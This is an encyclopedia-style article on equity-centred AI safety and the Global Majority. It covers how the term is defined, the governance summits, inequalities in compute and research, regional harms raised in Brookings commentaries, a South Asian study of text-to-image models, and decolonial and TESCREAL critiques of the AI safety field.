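# Equity-centred AI safety and the Global Majority's place in AI governance

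## What the Global Majority is and how AI safety became an international agenda

Equity-centred AI safety is an approach to defining, measuring and governing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that takes into account who bears the harm from AI systems and who makes the decisions about them, as well as the total harm. Most of the writing on it concerns the Global Majority, the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation or of treatment as racial minorities. Most of the world's population lives in these countries. Apart from China, which not everyone includes, they build very few of the most capable AI systems, and most had little part in writing the best-known rules for those systems.

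### Names for most of the world

"Global South" is the older term. It refers to states, and most governments and UN documents still use it. The World Economic Forum's *What's in a name?* (2023) traces the outlines of the Global South to a 1955 conference of non-aligned countries in Indonesia and describes the term's definition as still "squishy".

"Global Majority" began as a term for people. The Spectator Australia's *The myth of the global majority* (2024) quotes Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, a leadership consultant, as saying that the term came out of her work with London schools between 2003 and 2011. It gave a collective name to people whom British institutions called ethnic minorities, though together they make up most of humanity. Sunder Katwala, a British commentator whom the term covers, objected in *Apparently I’m part of the ‘global majority’, now* (2024) that it erases the distinct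 heritages of the groups it lumps together.

Writers on AI governance have since applied the term to countries. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) use it for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities outsiders have racialised as ethnic minorities. The condition about ethnic minorities seems to come from the London usage, since most Nigerians, for example, are an ethnic minority only outside Nigeria. The Carnegie Endowment's *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Majority* uses the term more loosely for everyone "beyond the Global North", which makes it almost a synonym for "Global South".

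Two other definitions are based on a country's position in AI rather than on race. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) defines the "Global AI Majority" as the population of countries, mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe, that have difficulty accessing and influencing advanced AI. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) keeps the older term "Global South" but defines it by a "non-core" position in the AI value chain, in the supply of infrastructure and in rule-making.

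All of these definitions include Kenya and Bolivia, but they differ on richer or more powerful countries. Where a definition does not name a country, the entry below follows from its wording.

| Definition | China | India | Singapore | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okolo and Raji: region, marginalisation, racialisation | Included, as an exception | Included | Right region, doubtful on marginalisation | Right region, doubtful on marginalisation |
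| Adan and colleagues: exclusion from AI and its governance | Region not listed | Included | Region listed, though rich in AI talent | Region not listed |
| Cai and Guan: non-core position in AI | Excluded, a pole beside the US and the EU | Included | Included through ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Included |

Including China makes the largest difference to whether the Global Majority can be described as already an AI power. In 2025 Chinese developers released 30 of the models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) classes as notable, second only to the United States. Chinese organisations also do safety work similar to that of Western laboratories. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists a framework for managing frontier risks that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI issued in July 2026. Yet China also presents itself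 as a partner of developing countries. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

India belongs under every definition, but it is not typical. Anjali Kaur notes in *From Divide to Delivery*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, that India generates about a fifth of the world's data but has about 3% of the world's data centre capacity. Singapore is wealthy, and it and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world. It also gave its name to the Singapore Consensus, a May 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety. Cai and Guan group the UAE and Saudi Arabia with India and Brazil as states capable enough to pursue autonomy in technology and rules. They put Pacific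 island states and Caribbean nations in another class, which relies largely on regional and international bodies for its rules. A claim about what "the Global Majority wants" is therefore hard to check unless its author says which countries are meant.

### Equity, voice and access

Equity means giving according to need, so that people who start from a worse position get more, whereas equality means giving everyone the same thing. A developer would be treating languages equally if it tested its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model decline or safely handle harmful requests) with a thousand prompts in each of fifty languages. If most of the failures turned up in a few low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data, an equitable test programme would put more of its effort there and let speakers of those languages help decide which answers count as harmful.

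The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), gives a practical reason for the distinction. Countries with access to the same AI tools do not benefit equally, because they also need data, skills and institutions to use them safely, and some countries have far more of these than others.

A second distinction is between two things the Global Majority lacks: access to models, chips and data, and a voice in setting the rules. Adan and colleagues treat these as separate aims, and a country can have one without much of the other. Kaur gives India as an example of access without voice. AI companies have offered hundreds of millions of users there free premium tools, and the country risks serving as a testing ground. Cai and Guan worry about voice without access, and think capability matters more than "seats at the table". They argue that it is easy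 to add developing countries to a list of signatories, but much harder to give them the means to evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy and build their own datasets.

According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI (today's most capable general-purpose models) or to take a meaningful part in governing it. The divide between countries with a voice in AI governance and those without therefore does not match the usual one between advanced and developing economies.

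### Two senses of "safety"

The term "AI safety" has a narrow and a broad sense, so people who say they support it can have almost no aims in common. In the narrow sense, it is work on highly capable AI systems to prevent misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) and loss of control. In the broad sense, it is work to prevent any serious harm from AI, including discrimination, the exploitation of workers and damage to social life.

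The best-known international classification of risks sits between the two, closer to the narrow one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote under the chairmanship of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- **Malicious use** covers scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, along with manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
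- **Malfunctions** are failures of reliability, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- **Systemic risks** come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. The two that the experts examine are disruption of labour markets and threats to human autonomy. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

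The experts cover only "emerging risks", meaning those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave broader social impacts to other efforts. Discrimination is not a separate topic among the eight they discuss. They also warn that the same risk may take different forms in different countries.

The African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024, as Okolo and Raji describe it, has four classes of risk. Environmental risks include electronic waste and the pressure of data centres on water supplies. System-level risks are bias, discrimination and failures of data protection. Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity. Both the strategy and the safety report cover jobs and misinformation. The strategy's four classes, as Okolo and Raji set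 them out, do not include biological weapons or loss of control, and none of the safety report's eight topics concerns water.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

AI safety became a subject for heads of government in November 2023, when Britain invited a group of states and companies to Bletchley Park. Governments then began to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and develop testing methods. The UN later created a scientific panel of 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue in which its member states discuss AI governance (UN News, 2026).

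| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris; Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
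| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly sets the terms of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 1 July 2026 | The UN panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |
| 2027 | The UN panel's first full report is due |

The summits dropped the word "safety" from their titles after Bletchley, and their subject changed too, though more slowly. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes the first three summits as concerned with frontier risks, safety research, networks of safety bodies and public interest AI, and says the needs of the Global Majority came to the front at Delhi. It also calls Delhi the first summit in a Global Majority country. Seoul had hosted one two years earlier, so its use of the term evidently excludes South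 Korea.

### Chips, models and papers

The imbalance is greatest in computing power, or compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI (October 2026). That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe and Japan. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

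The UN panel gives China a larger share, 15% against 75% for the United States, but it counts only the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Africa has 18% of the world's people but, according to Kaur, less than 1% of global data centre capacity.

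Models follow a similar pattern. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia appears in the ranking. Epoch AI hand-picked the models on the underlying list, so it may well miss smaller models built for local languages.

Research looks different. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, and India, with 7.6%, came out slightly ahead of the United States with 7.3%. By region the shares were:

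| Region | Share of AI publications, 2024 |
|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 26.4% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.5% |
| South Asia | 8.3% |
| North America | 8.2% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.8% |
| Unknown | 37.3% |

These figures come from Stanford HAI and cover only publications in English. The large unknown share makes the exact numbers uncertain, but sub-Saharan Africa's share would still be small unless a great many of the unknown papers were African. Excluding the unknown share raises the region's share only to about 1.3%. Publication volume is also a poor guide to influence. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had authors in the United States and 41 in China.

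Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers go abroad, which takes talent away from the countries that trained them. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

AI use is also uneven, though less so than AI production. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the *International AI Safety Report* puts the likely rate below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

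### Five positions

People who accept all of these figures still disagree about what to do. Some want AI safety to include the harms that people already suffer, such as surveillance and biased decisions. Decolonial critics, who analyse AI as a continuation of colonial relations of power, labour and knowledge, argue that inclusion in existing institutions is not enough. A third group argues that catastrophic risk, including human extinction, is a Global Majority concern in its own right. Others, including many governments, put access, development and sovereignty first, and a fifth group would start with the few states that build frontier AI. These groups disagree partly over values and partly over questions that evidence can help to settle: whether narrow safety research crowds out work on present harms, how well safeguards protect people who use languages other than English, who can claim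 to speak for the Global Majority, and whether a seat in an international body changes what that body does.

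## The case for including the harms people already suffer in AI safety

In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began to publish commentaries from five regions on what AI safety ought to mean there. Their common aim, according to Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, was to counter "Western-centric assumptions" in the field. Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at Brookings, opened the series. The argument of Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, runs in four steps:

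1. A few rich countries supply the dominant idea of safety, and it mainly serves their technology companies and institutions.
2. The resulting debate gives more attention to speculative risks, above all human extinction, than to harms that people already suffer.
3. The tests carry Western assumptions. Okolo's examples are MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. The last two lean heavily on American law, politics and culture.
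4. A system can therefore do well on the tests and still harm people whose languages and circumstances the testers never considered.

Okolo grants that the field has traditionally covered both immediate and long-term risks, so the complaint in the second step is about emphasis, which can be tested by counting research papers. The inference from tests to harms is weaker, because MMLU and SuperGLUE measure a model's capabilities rather than the damage it does. A model with unreliable knowledge of Nigerian law is less useful in Lagos, but showing that it is dangerous there requires further evidence.

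One of Okolo's remedies has the same gap, since it would mostly test competence rather than safety. Developers report how their models do on the American bar exam, and Okolo would add the West African school certificate, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. The medical exam comes closer to testing safety, because a wrong answer about a drug can injure a patient. Okolo's other recommendations are field research with affected communities, new safety frameworks that draw on more than one tradition of thought, money for Global Majority researchers to build their own datasets and models, and a move from exclusive summits to more open forums.

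### Five regions

The regional commentaries describe some of the missing harms. In the most concrete example, *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) describes a scam industry with centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The UN estimates that it involves hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficking victims, and Americans alone lost about $3.5 billion to it in 2023. Generative AI lets a scammer hold several conversations at once, and cloned voices and deepfake video help overcome a victim's suspicion.

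Ee and Kraprayoon want safety institutes to work with people who know how these gangs operate, because how much a model helps a criminal depends on what the criminal can already do. They also want developers to test safeguards in Southeast Asian languages and to offer defensive tools that the region can afford. These proposals don't require a new idea of safety, since fraud is already a standard topic in the field. The field lacks local knowledge, which was hard for Thailand and Vietnam to supply because they did not attend the Bletchley summit. *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*, a Brookings report with AI Safety Asia, recommends the region's open-source development and multilingual models as lessons for other countries.

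Ramlal (2025), in *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*, extends AI safety to include economic resilience and the reversal of "brain drain". Chatbots threaten jobs in call centres, which are important employers in the region. Many Caribbean Creole languages have no standard spelling and few digital texts, so AI systems misread them and safety mechanisms may misclassify what their speakers write. Ramlal also asks for capable models that need little computing power, because the islands face power cuts, unstable internet connections and hurricanes.

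Part of the problem in Latin America is how AI laws are drafted. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, finds that most of the region's AI bills mention safety but include no workable steps to achieve it. Peru passed the region's first AI law in 2023, but it contains no concrete measures. A Costa Rican bill written by ChatGPT requires developers to reduce bias but doesn't specify how. Brazil's bill, which followed three years of discussion, is the exception. It has a section on safety and a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's effects.

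Most of the bills follow the EU AI Act in sorting systems by level of risk. Levy Daniel prefers human rights impact assessments, because a risk-based law allows some risk to rights as long as the company meets certain requirements. The harms at issue are misleading answers in Spanish and the use of Latin Americans' personal data for training, with weaker privacy protection than Europeans have.

*AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025) focuses on energy and water. Data centres use about 5% of Australia's electricity and could use 15% by 2030, and AI facilities can take up to 6% of a district's water at peak times. Kereopa-Yorke calls for compulsory public reporting of both, with independent audits, and for Māori principles of authority and guardianship to apply to data. These figures are weak evidence of harm to the Pacific islands,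 because the electricity figure is for Australia and the water figure is not tied to a named Pacific site. Climate change is a stronger link, since emissions from data centres anywhere add to the sea-level rise that threatens Tuvalu, though the commentary does not estimate how much they add.

African researchers may be unable to examine AI models at all. In Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, points out that developers alone decide which parts of a model to share and with whom. Open models help less than one might expect because using them requires hardware. Among data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform, 1% had graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) on their own premises and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary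 laptops or free cloud services with tight limits. A single Nvidia A100, already an old chip, cost the equivalent of 75% of Kenya's annual GDP per head.

Chege proposes that African researchers form evaluation teams with common standards and specialise in work that developers neglect, such as tests in African languages or stress tests that simulate African conditions. Developers would then have a reason to include them.

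### An African agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, turn such concerns into a programme. They keep the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report* and fill them with African cases:

| Category | Risks in Africa | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance, disinformation, foreign influence, military use, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls | Ugandan police say that facial recognition cameras helped them to arrest more than 836 suspects; activists fear political use |
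| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, bias | Credit scoring that ignores informal earnings can shut people out of loans |
| Systemic risks | Job losses, environmental damage | The telecoms company MTN introduced a chatbot for customer queries, which affected call-centre jobs |

Existing harms evidently fit the mainstream classification, so including them does not require a new one. But the cases vary in quality. Some involve no AI, such as the conspiracy theories that led people to attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The figures for electronic waste cover all discarded electronics, with no estimate of AI's share.

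Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African states surveyed for the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Evidence of government policy, government action or work by a non-state body was enough for a state to qualify, and only Kenya had evidence of all three. But the data were collected between November 2021 and November 2023, ending at about the time of the Bletchley summit and before the African Union's continental strategy and South Africa's draft policy framework of 2024. They are therefore out of date as a description of Africa in 2026. The paper also counts 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, which could serve as a base.

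Their plan has five points:

1. Ground AI governance in human rights, with legal safeguards for the people most exposed to economic harm and a say for affected communities.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region and secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach the public about AI through online courses, school curricula and media-literacy campaigns.
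4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks for more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on risks and negotiate collectively with technology companies.

Progress on rights and literacy is harder to check than the creation of an institute, because neither has a point at which a government could call it finished. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, suggested starting smaller, with a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* credits Kenya with "encouraging first steps" but argues that the continent needs its own institutions to produce safety evidence more than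 it needs seats in other countries' networks. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports that panellists at a roundtable on safe and trusted AI also listed African safety institutes among the things to create. The forum has more support, since the African Union's strategy had already called for an annual conference, and the Union has appointed the experts whom the strategy wanted to advise it on AI, peace and security.

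### Text-to-image models in South Asia

Harms that ordinary testing misses are harder to document than harms that nobody has got round to addressing. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) is one attempt to document missed harms in text-to-image models, which produce pictures from a written prompt. The researchers recruited 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8), including 17 academics and 9 people who worked in museums, the arts and similar fields.

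Each participant joined two 90-minute focus groups with people who knew the same country. In the first, they discussed what makes a picture of their culture good or bad, and afterwards they suggested prompts. The researchers, who all worked at Google, built a set of 120 prompts from these suggestions. They ran each prompt on two models, chosen at random from four leading ones, and kept the first two images from each model. In the second session, every participant judged the images for four or five prompts.

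The participants identified three kinds of failure. Sometimes the models failed to recognise the subject. They depicted Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, as a lone man in what looked like royal dress, although they could imitate Monet well enough. At other times the models defaulted to a dominant culture. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and images for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours people who died defending the use of Bengali, contained Hindi text. The models also repeated stereotypes. They showed Peshawar as a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and they showed Dalits, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, surrounded by dirt and poverty.

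The differences among the participants support Okolo's argument better than the pictures do. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis objected that the models treated India as the whole of South Asia, a complaint the Indian groups made less forcefully. Participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalit life in depth, while others did not notice them. If Indians can overlook an error obvious to Bangladeshis, a tester in California will probably overlook it too.

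Qadri and colleagues do not present their work as a systematic evaluation. Four images per prompt are too few to show how often a failure occurs. All the participants spoke English, and many probably came from the urban upper classes. Because the researchers did not run a standard bias test on the same images, they show only that such a test would probably miss these failures. They studied the leading models of early 2023 or before, and current ones may behave quite differently.

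Participants said that pictures with errors such as a wrongly draped sari affect how others treat them, though it is open to doubt whether such errors are a safety matter. One Indian woman said that people abroad often ask her whether her country is full of slums, and participants feared that AI would lend authority to images of that kind. Some did not think better models were the remedy, because a model that could produce good *kalamkari*, a traditional textile art, might make mass production easier and push its practitioners further into obscurity.

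### How wide should "safety" be?

At a webinar in February 2025, Okolo asked the regional commentators what they meant by AI safety. Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the transcript, has five rather different answers:

| Speaker | Region | What AI safety covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grace Chege | Africa | Preventing harm to society from frontier AI, including current risks that could grow |
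| Jam Kraprayoon | Southeast Asia | In Kraprayoon's own work, the implications of AI for national security |
| Maia Levy Daniel | Latin America | Duties on those responsible for AI systems, to minimise harm and protect human rights |
| Craig Ramlal | Caribbean | Social wellbeing, ethics and fundamental rights, with data sovereignty and economic resilience |
| Ben Kereopa-Yorke | Oceania | Controlling present damage, including damage to the environment |

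Levy Daniel added that Spanish has no perfect translation for the term, since *seguridad* means both safety and security. Kraprayoon saw no agreed meaning in Southeast Asia either, and thought policymakers there worried mostly about missing out on AI.

One objection to definitions this far apart is that the word no longer guides anyone. A safety institute deciding which tests to run next gets little help from a definition that includes phone scams, Creole spelling and the emigration of engineers. Emigration is the clearest case, because it would hurt the Caribbean even if every AI system behaved perfectly, and the remedies are salaries and research funds, which no tester controls. Segun and colleagues have a different problem. They define AI safety as a field concerned with frontier models, but the surveillance cameras and credit-scoring systems in their examples need not involve frontier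 models.

One reply is that a broad law need not be vague. Brazil's bill and Costa Rica's both cover much more than catastrophic risk, but only Brazil's includes a method, because of the work that went into drafting it. Another reply is that the mainstream has already widened the term, since the *International AI Safety Report* counts labour market disruption as a systemic risk. The report's scope therefore includes a Caribbean call centre that replaces its staff with a chatbot, yet few people would call the report vague. Ramlal suggests one general definition for the world, from which each region would select what applies to it. That would let Caribbean regulators work on Creole languages without asking Britain to do the same, though an international body with a single budget would still have to choose among the regions' lists.

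The main argument for treating the harms people already suffer as part of AI safety, rather than leaving them to human rights, labour policy or consumer protection, is practical. Tech Policy Press notes that safety institutes often have voluntary arrangements with developers that let them examine models before release. Labour ministries and data protection offices generally do not. This access is a good reason to include harms that can be found by examining a model, such as demeaning stereotypes, misleading answers in Spanish or help with fraud. It does little to support including water use or job losses, because a regulator who wants to reduce those needs meter readings and employment figures more than early access to a model.

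Widening the term is also different from replacing one set of concerns with another, and the Brookings series contains both ideas. Kereopa-Yorke dismissed attempts to control future systems and told the webinar that the AI safety movement had turned into "technological theology". Chege and Kraprayoon are both concerned with frontier AI. In their article, Okolo, Wiaterek and Abungu expect the risks of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa, which suggests that Okolo's position is closer to Chege's and Kraprayoon's.

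Some people who put catastrophic risk first are looking for common ground too. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, an essay mainly about loss of control, finds common ground in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose their influence little by little as AI takes over more of the economy and public decisions. On that view, the loss of outsourced office work in Kenya or Jamaica could belong on the agendas for both present harms and catastrophic risk.

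### Are these harms specific to the Global Majority?

Most of these harms are not confined to the Global Majority. Okolo acknowledges that AI also disproportionately harms marginalised people in rich countries, including Black, Indigenous and disabled people. Segun and colleagues cite a well-known study of facial analysis software built outside Africa, which found error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. Qadri and colleagues say the three failures they identify are "not necessarily unique to South Asia". Scam centres in Myanmar rob Americans, and the electricity figures in Kereopa-Yorke's commentary are from a rich country.

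The usual argument is that the same harm does more damage where people have less protection against it. Segun and colleagues call the risks of frontier AI universal but expect their effects to be unequal. This is plausible because nearly 230 million Africans face water scarcity, many governments do not enforce the data protection laws they have, and Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers whose jobs may be easy to automate. But the argument infers greater damage from greater vulnerability, and none of these works measures the same harm in both a rich country and a poor one.

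Low use of AI should also reduce some harms. In much of Africa, probably fewer than one person in ten uses it, so fewer people can take bad advice from a chatbot. Other harms reach people who do not use AI. A police camera scans everyone who walks past, and a foreign company can automate a job in Nairobi without the worker's consent.

If the same kinds of harm occur across countries, rich countries have their own reasons to pay for wider testing. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that prompts in less common languages can get round a model's safeguards, so a weakness in one language can put people everywhere at risk. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make a similar appeal to governments in emerging economies, arguing that spending on safety supports innovation rather than holding it back.

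Any developer can check whether its model demeans an oppressed group, but the check requires local knowledge. For example, when Qadri and colleagues showed pictures of "a Dalit family celebrating Diwali", it took a Dalit academic to point out that the celebrations depicted were those of upper-caste Hindus.

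## The decolonial case that inclusion is not enough

A developer that hires a Dalit academic to check its images still chooses which images to check, what counts as an error and whether to correct it. Decolonial critics object to that division of power. They recognise most of the harms that advocates of a broader AI safety describe, but trace them to the relations that colonial rule created between rich and poor countries. They doubt that better tests or wider consultation will change those relations.

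### Colonialism after the colonies

The theory separates colonialism from *coloniality*. Under colonialism, a foreign power took land, exploited labour and natural resources, and ran social institutions directly. Coloniality, a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, is what survived independence: the habit of ranking peoples and their knowledge, and the economic ties that go with it. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, applied the idea to AI research. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, so the critique came partly from inside the industry. They describe five "sites of coloniality":

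| Site | Complaint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic decisions | Automated systems carry old discrimination into policing, welfare and identity checks | Digital identity schemes in India and Kenya |
| Ghost work | Companies buy data labelling cheaply where labour law is limited | Annotation work in former colonies |
| Beta-testing | Companies try out software on people with little legal protection | Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya |
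| AI governance | Rich countries write rules that poorer ones copy or have to follow | The Osaka Track, a 2019 declaration on data flows |
| International development | Outsiders prescribe AI for social problems and keep control of it | Some "AI for Good" programmes |

Beta-testing on weakly protected people is a case of "ethics dumping", the export of practices that a company could not get away with at home. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed its tools in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, partly because those countries had weaker data protection laws, and intended to use them later in the United States and Britain. That order is right for Nigeria but not for Kenya, whose election came after the American presidential election and the Brexit referendum of 2016. Their other cases are from rich countries.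 New Zealand's government aimed an early child welfare algorithm at Māori families, and the data analytics firm Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval.

Data extraction is harder to document. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss group Personaldata.io mapped flows of data and knowledge out of 39 African countries. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that most of the subcontractors receiving these flows are in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and that their clients include Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. The map shows where the data goes but not the terms on which it is supplied. As with Kenya's tea exports, whether the trade is exploitative depends on what suppliers get in return and whether they could have refused.

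### One idea of knowledge

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane extends this argument to private companies, which in Birhane's view now play the role the colonial state once did. Western firms offer AI as the answer to African social problems that they barely understand. Their products often suit local conditions poorly, yet they crowd out African ones and leave the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure.

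In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi argues that Western thought made rationality the mark of a person, that AI research set out to imitate rationality, and that people judged less rational have long been treated as less than persons. Mhlambi's alternative is Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which a person becomes a person through other persons. Ubuntu changes what counts as harm. A lending app that shames defaulters by messaging all their contacts would fail this standard even if its credit scores were perfectly accurate. A familiar worry about relational ethics is that communities can mistreat their own members, so an Ubuntu standard would still need some protection for individuals who disagree.

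In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Rachel Adams calls growing inequality the biggest threat to what AI could achieve and wants wealthy countries to lose their hold on how AI is produced, as well as how it is used. The University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), an account of the book's launch, describes AI as a political project that reduces human flourishing to productivity, efficiency and optimisation. Adams also co-wrote the African agenda for AI safety, so someone can evidently work for inclusion while thinking it is not enough.

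### Wynter and whose harm counts as a catastrophe

The most ambitious version of the argument comes from the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who was not writing about AI. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, set out the argument of Wynter's 2003 essay roughly as follows:

1. A society works with some description of what a human being is, which Wynter calls a "descriptive statement".
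2. Christian Europe defined people by their relation to God. Secular Europe replaced this with a contrast between the rational human and the subhuman, and put Black and Indigenous peoples on the wrong side of it to justify slavery and colonialism.
3. The rational human, whom Wynter calls "Man", was really one kind of person: Western, white and bourgeois.
4. Man came to stand for everyone. Wynter calls this "overrepresentation". Whatever protects Man then looks like a benefit to humanity, while harm to other people looks like a sectional complaint.

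Silva and Oduro treat the scope of AI safety as a descriptive statement of this kind, because it determines which harms people call catastrophes and which they call bias. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe it is, and support this with a count of how rarely safety papers mention race.

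The count does not establish that. Most definitions of catastrophe depend on scale and on whether the damage can be undone, and human extinction would kill every Black person along with everyone else. A researcher who cared equally about all people could still put extinction first. But Tegmark's remark is also incomplete, because it gives no reason to neglect surveillance unless extinction is fairly likely and money spent on one problem is unavailable for the other.

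Wynter's argument works better as an explanation of how companies measure severity. Under frontier safety frameworks, the policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, developers mostly watch for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harm that builds up through millions of separate decisions about loans or medical care may never trigger a safeguard, however large the total. Silva and Oduro mention two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Both show that a company can write such a trigger if it wants one. One can also reject a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks without relying on Wynter's history, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) does by arguing from how best to define the field.

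### The roots of AI safety

*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, makes a historical charge against the field. Gebru had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies that Gebru and Torres group together: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four are about remaking humanity through technology, Rationalism is a movement for clearer thinking, effective altruism is a movement for more effective charity, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.

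As Silva and Oduro summarise it, Gebru and Torres argue that much of AI safety descends from this bundle, which itself descends from eugenics. The bundle inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and a view of intelligence as something to maximise. Its believers also hold that a technology powerful enough to create paradise could destroy humanity, and conclude that they had better build it first.

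Some of the history is solid. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Critics have mostly objected to grouping these ideas together. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh's *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) argues that an early version of the charge ignores the left-wing history of these ideas and resembles a conspiracy theory. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) objects to treating people who disagree sharply as a single movement. They disagree even about whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

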